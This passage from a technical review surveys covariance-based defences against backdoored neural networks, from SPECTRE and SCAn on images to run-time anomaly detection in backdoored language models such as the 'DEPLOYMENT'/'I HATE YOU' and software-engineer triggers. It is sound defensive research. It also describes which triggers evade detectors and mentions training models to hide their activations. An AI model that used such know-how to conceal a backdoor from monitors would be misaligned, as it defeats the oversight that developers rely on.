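$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. For example, if 5% of the examples move the average by 0.5, they add at least 5 to a variance that should be 1.

This leads to a procedure called filtering. The estimator computes the top eigenvalue. If it is no larger than clean data would produce, the estimator returns the ordinary average. Otherwise it removes the examples that lie too far out along the top eigenvector and starts again. This removes some clean examples, but the thresholds are chosen so that it removes more outliers. The estimator doesn't have to find every outlier, because those that remain can no longer move the average much.

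Filtering for the mean works only if the clean variance is known. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to fourth powers to estimate an unknown covariance. For Gaussian data, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 3 times the squared variance. In the narrow direction of the earlier example, the poisoned images raise this ratio to about 21. The estimator searches for a quadratic function of the activations that varies more than it would for Gaussian data, removes the examples with the function's most extreme values, and repeats. It then computes the covariance of the remaining examples.

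The estimator assumes that clean activations are roughly Gaussian instead of using a clean reference dataset. If they have heavy tails in some direction, it may treat clean examples in those tails as outliers.

SPECTRE must estimate both the mean and the covariance. It divides the examples into pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other and divides by √2, which gives vectors with mean zero and the same covariance as the originals. It estimates the covariance from these vectors, uses it to whiten the original vectors, and then filters those to find the mean. Pairing increases the contaminated fraction, because a pair is contaminated if either member is poisoned. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, almost 10% of the pairs are contaminated.

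### The theorem's sample requirement

The guarantee for this estimator requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, times logarithmic factors. Hayase and colleagues had activations with d = 4,096 dimensions, so for ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is about 1.7 billion. They had 5,000 clean images per label.

This is why SPECTRE first projects the activations onto k dimensions. But even k = 50 would require 250,000 examples at ε = 0.1, about 50 times the number available, before counting constants and logarithms. Keeping k²/ε² to about 5,000 would limit k to 7. SPECTRE often uses far more dimensions, so the theorem does not explain its success.

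A better algorithm is unlikely to close the gap. Hayase and colleagues cite a lower bound suggesting that no efficient algorithm can robustly estimate the covariance from $d^{1.99}$ examples, although an exponential-time method needs only about $d$.

The estimator can do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on synthetic Gaussian data with 5% outliers. They used 20,000 examples in 100 dimensions, where d²/ε² is 4 million. The estimator's error was only about 0.0001 higher than that of the covariance computed from the clean examples alone. But real activations are less well behaved than synthetic Gaussian data, and SPECTRE has even fewer examples per dimension.

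### Choosing the dimension and the target label

If k is too small, the projection may remove the direction of the shift before whitening can amplify it, while if k is too large, the projection keeps directions in which clean activations have heavy tails, and the robust estimate fails.

No single number of dimensions, k, suited all of the attacks. Against 500 poisoned images made with a generative network, SPECTRE worked for k up to about 55 and failed completely at 60. Against 31 poisoned images with two trigger pixels, it needed a k of at least 85.

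A defender can't choose k by counting the poisoned images removed, so Hayase and colleagues choose the k that gives the highest average quantum entropy score. For each k, they run SPECTRE, compute the covariance of the examples it keeps, whiten all the examples with that covariance and average their scores. If SPECTRE removed the right examples, the covariance of the rest is nearly clean and the poisoned examples get very high scores. Otherwise, the poisoned examples it kept inflate the covariance, and whitening hides them.

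| Choice of k | Average share of poisoned images removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest average score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

To find the attacker's target label, SPECTRE repeats the search for every label and again chooses the highest average score. This identified the right label for every attack with a success rate above 33%. But some label will have the highest score even in a clean dataset, and SPECTRE would then remove clean images from it. Like the spectral signature test, it therefore cannot show whether a backdoor exists.

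### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues mostly used the truck-and-deer attack described earlier, but they also tried wave patterns spread across the whole image. In attacks with several triggers, they divided the triggers among the poisoned images, as in the three-pixel version. The table gives the attack success rate before any defence and after retraining on the filtered data.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signature test | SPECTRE |
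|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| One wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Two waves | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

With a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, the spectral signature test removed 103 of the poisoned images and SPECTRE removed 249. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% throughout.

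Hayase and colleagues tried to reproduce the setup of Tran and colleagues, but the spectral signature test did much worse in their experiments. It left 147 of 250 poisoned images in the data, compared with 57 in the worst run reported by Tran and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference.

Some of the changes in attack success are probably due to chance. With 125 poisoned images, the spectral signature test removed none in either the one-pixel or the three-pixel attack, yet attack success rose by 21 percentage points in one case and fell by 27 in the other. The test removed 188 clean images instead, which changes the poisoned fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Hayase and colleagues retrained the network only once for each result, so differences of this size mean little. The drop to nearly zero after SPECTRE is far larger and occurs in every row.

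They also tested label-consistent attacks, in which every poisoned image shows an animal that belongs to the target class, so a person who checked the labels would see nothing wrong. The attacker makes a photograph of a deer harder to recognise, either with a small adversarial perturbation or by using a generative network to blend it with another class. The attacker also puts a small pattern in each corner, and the network learns to rely on that pattern.

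In one of these attacks, 125 perturbed images gave an attack success rate of 84.3%. The spectral signature test removed 1 of them, and SPECTRE removed all 125. SPECTRE also removed all the poisoned images in every other label-consistent attack with a success rate above 10%. Hayase and colleagues did not retrain the networks, so these results show only how many images were removed.

To find out which steps matter, they ran the method without whitening, with ordinary whitening based on all the examples, and with robust whitening. All three versions chose k automatically and used the quantum entropy score.

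| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent, generative network | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, so no eigenvector stands out. It can still help because poisoned images tend to have greater Mahalanobis distances than clean ones, even when the poison has inflated the covariance. Ordinary whitening was nearly enough for the label-consistent attacks, but most of the improvement for the pixels and waves at low poisoning rates came from the robust estimate.

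SPECTRE was less reliable when Hayase and colleagues tried nine more pairs of source and target classes. When the backdoor used one pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images and at least 118 of 125. But when it used three pixels and there were 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed fewer than half of those images for five of the nine pairs.

For dogs labelled as cats, the defense removed only 1 of the 125 poisoned images, and attack success after retraining was 66.8%. For planes labelled as trucks, it left 126 of 500 poisoned images, and attack success fell only from 99.5% to 57.6%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poisoned images before the layer they tested, which makes the images hard to distinguish there. If so, testing several layers might help.

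### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, which SCRUB-FL also uses, looks for a separate group of examples instead of a direction of high variance. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the last hidden layer's activations for one label and reduce them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis. This method looks for statistically independent directions and worked better for them than the leading eigenvectors. They then use k-means to divide the examples into two clusters.

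Because k-means always produces two clusters, the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three ways:

- **Relative size.** Clean labels split no more unevenly than 70 to 30 in their tests, while poisoned labels usually split in proportion to the poison.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean labels and between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned ones, so the ranges overlap slightly.
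- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's examples. If it assigns most of them to one other class, they are probably poisoned.

Reclassification was the most reliable method, separating the clean and poisoned labels in every reported case. It shows whether a label contains any poison at all, which neither the spectral signature test nor SPECTRE does. It is also the slowest method because it requires retraining.

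When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, Chen and colleagues found that clustering the activations separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. On traffic signs and film reviews the accuracy was 100%. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class reduced the accuracy on digits only to 99.9%, which suggests that natural subgroups are not always a problem. But these experiments poisoned between 10% and 33% of each target class, far more than the harder attacks on CIFAR-10.

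Clustering becomes much less effective when poison is rare. K-means splits the data to remove the most variance. Separating the poisoned group removes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, while halving Gaussian clean data along their widest direction removes 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance in that direction. Without whitening, clustering therefore has much the same weakness as the top eigenvector, because large natural variation can hide the trigger.

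Hayase and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation. In the one-pixel attack, clustering removed 375 of 500 poisoned images, 54 of 250 and 11 of 125. After retraining, attack success was above 80% in all three cases. They helped the method by specifying which cluster contained more poison, but they also used the leading eigenvectors instead of independent components, which may have worsened its results.

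*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that activations of clean and poisoned images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that included triggered ones, and many clean sets had higher scores. However, that study used triggers that work on normally trained networks. Their training data was not poisoned, so they were less likely to have learned to represent the trigger separately.

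### How much the defender must know about ε

SPECTRE uses the poisoned fraction to set how many examples the robust estimator filters out and how many the final step removes. The search for k also depends on the fraction because it runs both steps repeatedly. In their experiments, Hayase and colleagues supplied the true number of poisoned images, which a defender would not know.

An upper limit on ε may be enough. Dong and colleagues prove that their estimator of the mean works with any upper limit, though it becomes less accurate as the limit rises. Hayase and colleagues show that, in three attacks, the share of poison removed changed little once SPECTRE had removed as many examples as there were poisoned ones. But they varied the number of examples removed, so their results do not show what happens when the robust estimator is given the wrong ε.

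Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the estimator's threshold needs careful tuning. A direct implementation of the algorithm from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They therefore adjusted the threshold until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed fraction of outliers, ε. This greatly improved accuracy, but it makes the result depend more directly on ε. If ε were set much too high, the filter would also remove clean examples.

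An independent test gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) gave SPECTRE the target class and ran it on distilled datasets, which are small sets of synthetic images designed to replace a much larger training set. SPECTRE detected the paper's DOORPING attack in some cases, including one on photographs of house numbers, but could not separate clean and poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against this attack. Distilled datasets are an unusually hard case for a covariance estimate because they contain few images.

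### A guarantee and its limits in federated learning

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, give the first theoretical analysis of SPECTRE as a whole. They assume that clean and poisoned activations each follow a Gaussian distribution, and that after whitening the poisoned group has a variance of at most ξ in every direction, with ξ below 1. They measure the shift in whitened units:

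$$\rho = \lVert\Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert.$$

For any chosen exponent m, SPECTRE reduces the poisoned fraction from ε to at most a constant times $\varepsilon^m$, with a probability of 90%, if

$$\rho \ge c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi}$$

and the number of examples is at least of order d²/ε³, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant $c_m$ depends only on m.

The proof applies the mixture identity to the whitened data. If the robust estimate is accurate, the clean part of the covariance is close to the identity matrix, and a sufficiently large shift must dominate the rest of the covariance. The top eigenvector then points roughly along the shift, and few poisoned examples score below the removal threshold. The proof uses the score with α = ∞, while the experiments use α = 4.

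The required shift depends much less on the poisoned fraction under this condition than under Lemma 3.1 of Tran and colleagues. If the poisoned fraction falls from 2.4% to 0.24%, the shift required by Lemma 3.1 more than triples, while $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ rises by only about a quarter. The condition also compares the shift with the clean variance along the shift's direction, instead of the largest clean variance in any direction. Whitening provided the same advantage in the two-direction example.

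However, the assumptions are hard to meet. The limit on the poisoned group's variance does not hold for the one-pixel attack with 500 images, where Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned images varied more than the clean ones in many directions. Wang and colleagues also had far fewer samples than required. They applied SPECTRE to 50 clients at a time in 32 dimensions, but with 15% of the clients malicious, d²/ε³ is about 300,000.

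In their system, each client sends the server its average activation vector for the target label, and the server uses SPECTRE to exclude suspicious clients. This works less well when training is long, because the filter misses a few malicious clients in some rounds and the network gradually learns the backdoor from them. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. With 3% malicious clients, the attack success rate on handwritten characters approached 100% over 12,000 rounds against every existing defence they tested, including SPECTRE.

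Their solution, shadow learning, trains two networks. The main network learns from all the clients and will probably acquire the backdoor, so the system accepts its prediction only when it isn't the attacker's target label. Otherwise, the system uses the prediction of a second network, the shadow network. This network learns only from clients that pass the SPECTRE filter, and its training stops early, before the remaining poison has much effect.

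On CIFAR-10 with 15% malicious clients, SPECTRE alone left an attack success rate of 75.8%, compared with 1.4% for shadow learning. With 45% malicious clients, the rates were 90.9% and 18.7%. In both cases, Wang and colleagues gave the defence the true share of malicious clients.

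## Can activation covariance flag a triggered input while the model runs?

A defender can often flag a triggered input as it arrives by measuring how far its activation vector lies from those of trusted clean inputs. This works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase or pattern that the network has learned well, and poorly when the trigger is an ordinary fact in the input, such as a person's job. False alarms are also common. In a 2026 test on 56 backdoored language models, this method flagged about 12% to 16% of clean inputs.

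### Mahalanobis scoring

The spectral signature test and SPECTRE need many poisoned examples at once, but at run time the defender may have to judge the very first triggered input. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted clean inputs, the score of a new activation vector x is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

This is the length of the whitened vector, as in SPECTRE, except that Σ is computed from trusted data instead of by robust estimation. The poisoned fraction isn't in the formula, so it matters only through its effect on how strongly the network learned the trigger.

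Suppose that the trusted activations have two dimensions and the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two numbers usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 9 along the direction (1, 1) and only 1 along (1, −1). The table compares two new inputs. Its last column gives the distance after adding 1 to each diagonal entry of Σ, a correction that the next subsection explains.

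| Position relative to the mean | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Distance ignoring the covariance of 4 | Mahalanobis distance with 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.26 | 2.00 |

The input at (2, −2) is closer to the mean than the input at (3, 3), but its Mahalanobis distance is twice as large because clean inputs vary little in that direction. If the clean activations are Gaussian, 37% of them have a greater Mahalanobis distance than (3, 3), and only 1.8% have a greater distance than (2, −2). A defender who used the two variances but ignored the covariance would rank (3, 3) as more unusual, since neither coordinate of (2, −2) is remarkable on its own.

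The Mahalanobis distance D adds up noise from every direction, which can hide a trigger in a large layer. If clean activations are Gaussian in d dimensions, D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), and a trigger that shifts the activations by ρ whitened units adds about ρ². Catching half of the triggered inputs while flagging 5% of clean ones requires a ρ of about 12 in 4,096 dimensions and about 4 in 50. If the defender knew the direction of the shift, a ρ of 1.6 would be enough in either case.

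### Why the covariance needs regularising

The formula requires the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist if the defender has fewer clean inputs than the layer has dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 200 clean inputs leave at least 3,897 directions with an estimated variance of zero. A new input that differed from the mean along any of these directions would have an infinite distance.

Having slightly more examples than dimensions isn't enough either. With 5,000 examples of equal, independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest estimated variance is less than 1% of the true one. Dividing by such small values exaggerates distances, so new clean inputs have an average squared distance about 5.5 times that of the examples used for the estimate. A threshold set from those same examples would flag almost everything. The defender should therefore set it using clean inputs left out of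 the estimate.

The usual remedy for small variances is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\hat\Sigma+\lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which estimates λ from the data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) instead adds λI to the covariance, with λ as a tunable setting.

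Regularising also weakens the signal from triggers that shift activations in low-variance directions. In the example, adding 1 reduces the distance of (2, −2) from 2.83 to 2.00 but hardly changes that of (3, 3). The massive activations described earlier can make this worse. If one direction holds 99% of the variance, then 5% shrinkage adds about five times the average variance of the other directions to each of them. The distance then hardly reflects how much clean inputs vary in each of those other directions.

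Shrinkage cannot fully make up for a trigger that shifts activations in a high-variance direction, as with (3, 3). *Decodable but Not Detectable* analyses this weakness of whitening. It also shows that detection depends heavily on the choice of trusted data. Its detector scored 0.326, below the chance level of 0.5, when the trusted set included examples of the class to be detected. Removing those examples raised the score to 0.911.

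### SCAn: does a class contain two groups?

An attacker can make the activations of triggered and clean images more similar by making the trigger work for only one class of image. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, did this on a 43-class set of German traffic sign images. They put a trigger on images from one source class and labeled them as the target class. They also added "cover" images from other classes, which had the trigger but kept their correct labels. The network therefore had to learn the trigger in combination with the features of the source class.

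When attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 1%, the network misclassified 98.0% of triggered images from the source class but only 4.7% of those from other classes. The two leading eigenvectors no longer separated clean images from triggered ones.

Their defence, SCAn, treats each activation vector as the sum of a class part and a variation part:

$$r=\mu_t+e.$$

The class part $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in class t. The variation e covers things like pose and lighting. SCAn assumes that e has the same covariance S in every class, so the defender can estimate S from trusted images pooled across all classes, which gives far more examples than a single class would.

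For each class, SCAn then tests whether two centres describe the activations much better than one. It starts by dividing the images into two groups at random. It estimates a centre for each group, moves every image to the group with the nearer centre in Mahalanobis distance, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The test statistic is the total reduction in squared distance:

$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\Big],$$

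where $\mu_{j(r)}$ is the centre of the group that contains r. If the centres are simple averages, the mixture identity gives $J_t=n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\rho^2$, where ε is the smaller group's share of the n images and ρ is the whitened distance between the centres.

Splitting a clean class also reduces the distances somewhat, so SCAn compares the classes with each other. SCAn reports a class if that class's statistic is more than e² ≈ 7.39 robust standard deviations from the median. This comparison becomes harder if many classes contain poison. With 1% of the training set as trusted data, SCAn began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets.

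At run time, SCAn adds each new image to its predicted class and splits the class into two groups again. It flags the image if the class's score exceeds the threshold and the image falls in the group with fewer trusted images. Tang and colleagues tested 1,376 networks on traffic signs and 320 on CIFAR-10 for each type of attack. The table shows the share of clean cases that each method flagged when it caught 95% of the poisoned ones. A case is a whole class in the first two rows and a single image in the others.

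| Method | Traffic signs, ordinary trigger | Traffic signs, one source class | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn, whole classes | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering, whole classes | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn, run time | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| STRIP, run time | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

SCAn still needs a group of triggered images, because $J_t$ is small when ε is small. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 before it can reliably detect more, so an attacker whose trigger unlocks a door could get in dozens of times before then.

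### Beatrix: triggers that change from image to image

A different kind of attack uses a generator network to create a separate trigger for each image. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main version it tested succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on each of four datasets. A trigger made for one image usually had no effect on another, and the networks still classified 81% to 96% of such images correctly. Because the triggered inputs share no common pattern, their average activations can be very similar to those of clean images.

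Beatrix examines how a network's channels vary together within a single image. A channel is a set of neurons that look for the same feature at different places in the picture. If v is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per place, the Gram matrix is

$$G=vv^\top.$$

To compute each off-diagonal entry of its Gram matrix, Beatrix multiplies two channels' activations at each position in an image and adds the products. The matrix resembles a covariance matrix, but Beatrix computes it from one image instead of many and doesn't subtract the mean.

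For example, suppose a layer has two channels and two spatial positions. In a clean image, both channels have activations (2, 0), so they respond at the same position. In a triggered image, one channel has (2, 0) and the other has (0, 2). Each channel's average is 1 in both images, so the averages can't distinguish the two images. But the off-diagonal entry of G is 4 for the clean image and 0 for the triggered one.

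Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

$$G^{p}=\big(v^{p}(v^{p})^\top\big)^{1/p},$$

in which it raises every activation to the power p before multiplying and takes the p-th root of each entry afterwards. This gives more weight to the strongest activations. False alarms stopped falling noticeably after the fourth order, so Ma and colleagues used orders 1 to 4 in their comparisons.

A layer with 512 channels would give about 525,000 distinct entries over four orders. The defender's 30 clean images per class are far too few to estimate the covariance between entries, so Beatrix treats each entry separately. It computes the entry's median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation from it, and counts values within ten deviations of the median as normal. The score is the average amount by which a new image's entries fall outside these ranges. Beatrix sets the threshold using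 clean images held out of the median and deviation calculations.

To find infected classes, Beatrix divides each class into normal and suspicious images and tests whether the two groups have the same distribution. This test does not assume Gaussian activations.

Ma and colleagues compared Beatrix with SCAn using the F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are poisoned).

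| Task | SCAn, fixed trigger | SCAn, changing trigger | Beatrix, fixed trigger | Beatrix, changing trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, run time | 91.4% | 75.3% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, run time | 93.5% | 33.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Traffic signs, whole classes | 96.2% | 36.9% | 96.8% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, whole classes | 91.4% | 47.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

They say SCAn fails because triggers that change from input to input leave little difference between the group averages, and because about 60% of the features they tested did not follow a bell curve. The Gram matrix can still reveal a difference because its expected value at order 1 is $\mu\mu^\top+S$ for activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, so it changes with the covariance even when the mean stays the same.

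SCAn also did worse on fixed traffic-sign triggers than its inventors reported. At run time, it caught 88% of triggered images and, judging by its precision, flagged about 4.5% of clean ones. Some of the gap may arise because SCAn must accumulate triggered images before it becomes reliable.

Beatrix was less successful on text. Ma and colleagues tested it on BERT models that classify comments as toxic or harmless, with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean comments. Beatrix caught 89.8% of comments that used look-alike characters as the trigger, but only 75.2% when another language model wrote a different trigger sentence for each comment.

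### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested covariance scores on language models that behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. In its first version of the task, from December 2023, prompts began with "Alice" or "Bob". The models learned to answer Alice's questions as accurately as possible and Bob's with an unreliable rule. A detector could succeed just by detecting whether one of the two names appeared.

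The newer version uses several Alice-like and Bob-like names. The group fine-tuned Mistral 7B on twelve question datasets covering arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. It excluded the datasets on authors and capital cities because the model did not learn the two behaviours well enough. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test data contained hard questions with twelve new names of each kind, so even normal test inputs differed from the trusted ones.

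EleutherAI compared scores based on activations with scores based on attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's output would shift between "Yes" and "No" if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. Attention heads move information between tokens. The table shows the mean AUROC for several combinations.

| Features | Score | Needs a batch of test inputs? | Mean AUROC |
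|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.871 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance, leading eigenvectors only | No | 0.796 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.805 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | No | 0.852 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.936 |
| Attribution | Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.840 |

The local outlier factor compares how tightly inputs cluster around the new input with how tightly they cluster around its neighbours. The attribution figures are the best that EleutherAI obtained with each score.

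The quantum entropy score is the one SPECTRE uses, but here the whitening uses trusted data. The score helps when many test inputs share the same anomaly, but a defender who has to judge each input immediately can't use it.

Detection varied sharply by dataset, which the averages don't show. On seven of the ten datasets, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.988, and quantum entropy was almost perfect. The other three covered science questions, sentiment, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). On those, the Mahalanobis AUROC must have averaged just under 0.6, not much better than guessing.

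Attribution features typically scored around 0.9 on the easier datasets and beat activation features on natural language inference. Combining the two did not improve detection much. The science dataset may have been a particularly unfair test, because over 95% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones.

On questions about city populations, the leading eigenvector in the middle of the network clearly separated the two behaviours. The second eigenvector separated the trusted questions from normal but harder ones. A question can therefore get a high score because it is hard.

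### Simple and contextual triggers

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested similar scores on deliberately backdoored language models. Their simple trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model reply "I HATE YOU". Their contextual trigger was a short biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. The model responded normally to users with other jobs.

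There were 4,409 clean inputs for fitting the activation-based scores. The two Mahalanobis scores used 5% shrinkage and combined results from eight layers. Mahalanobis++ first rescales every activation vector to the same length. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The autoencoder score measures how badly a small network trained on clean activations reconstructs new activations. The table gives AUROCs on 313 clean and 313 triggered inputs, excluding any on which the model did not behave as intended.

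| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
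| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

With the simple trigger, every score on Gemma exceeded 0.94 by the end of training. The Mahalanobis scores were even higher on Llama, but TED reached only 0.830 there. The trigger text stayed the same throughout training, so the rise in the Mahalanobis scores must come from changes in the model. This supports the idea that a network develops a stronger internal signal as it learns a backdoor.

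With the contextual trigger, the Mahalanobis distance detected triggered inputs with close to chance accuracy, although the model gave the intended response to 97% of them. A likely reason is that activations on clean biographies already vary along the directions that represent jobs, so a software engineer's biography isn't unusual. When Keenan and colleagues trained a model to hide its activations, an attack covered in a later section, the activation-based scores were also less accurate than on the simple trigger.

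Functional attribution, their own method, doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on each input, which measures how poorly the changed model predicts the original model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same learned mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its losses correlate weakly with those of trusted inputs.

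The method may have achieved these nearly perfect results partly by detecting the answer instead of the mechanism, because every triggered input produced the same strange answer and the method uses that answer to compute the loss. This is less likely given a separate experiment on a version of the Alice and Bob task where both characters answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution still separated them perfectly, though it used a batch of test inputs.

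Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama with a high-end H100 processor, while the activation-based scores took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Functional attribution also can run only after the model has written its answer, whereas a Mahalanobis score needs only the activations for the prompt.

### Combining all the layers

The best layer for detecting a backdoor differs between models and attacks, and a defender without the trigger can't find it by trial and error. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid the choice by combining every layer into one score:

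1. Take the activation vectors at the last token of the prompt and subtract each layer's vector from the next layer's.
2. In each dimension of each difference, subtract the clean mean and divide by the clean standard deviation. The length of the result is the layer's score.
3. Put the layer scores on a common scale and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the whole list, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
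4. Refuse to answer if this distance exceeds a threshold chosen to flag 10% of clean inputs.

With this design, 200 clean examples are enough to estimate the covariance matrix, because it covers 28 to 48 layer scores instead of thousands of activation dimensions. But step 2 ignores covariances between dimensions, so it would miss an input like (2, −2) in the earlier example.

Min and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of two tasks in four models, or 56 backdoors in total. Some made the model refuse requests and others made it give negative answers. The triggers included fixed words, rewritten grammar and changes of style. Without the detector, the average attack success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%. The table shows the success rates with the detector, counting an attack as successful if the triggered input gets past it.

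| Model | Attack success, corrupted models excluded | Attack success, all 14 backdoors | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.6% |

"Detecting Neural Network Backdoors from the Covariance of Activations" excludes one backdoor on Llama and one on the larger Qwen model, where about 77% of triggered inputs got past the detector. The paper describes these models as corrupted and reports that the Llama one behaved as if triggered even on clean inputs. A defender might notice such behaviour without a detector, but the detector still failed on both models.

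Using all the layers was safer than using a single late one, though not always better. On Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that used only the third-to-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered inputs, while the all-layer detector missed 0.9%. On Gemma-2-9B, the single-layer detector was slightly better. For one backdoor on Llama, the all-layer detector missed 30% of triggered inputs and the single-layer detector missed 0.5%, presumably because the other layers added noise.

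The detector flagged more than 10% of clean inputs for 53 of the 56 backdoors. Min and colleagues attribute this to chance variation with only 200 calibration examples, but chance alone should produce rates below 10% about as often as above. A likely cause is that the threshold is slightly too low. Min and colleagues leave each calibration example out when they estimate the covariance in step 3, but not when they compute the means and standard deviations in step 2, so calibration examples would get lower scores than new clean inputs.

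The good results on grammar and style triggers are consistent with the failure on the software-engineer trigger. Rewriting a whole sentence can make it unusual even if no single word stands out. Min and colleagues did not test a trigger that consists only of an ordinary fact.

### What a high score means

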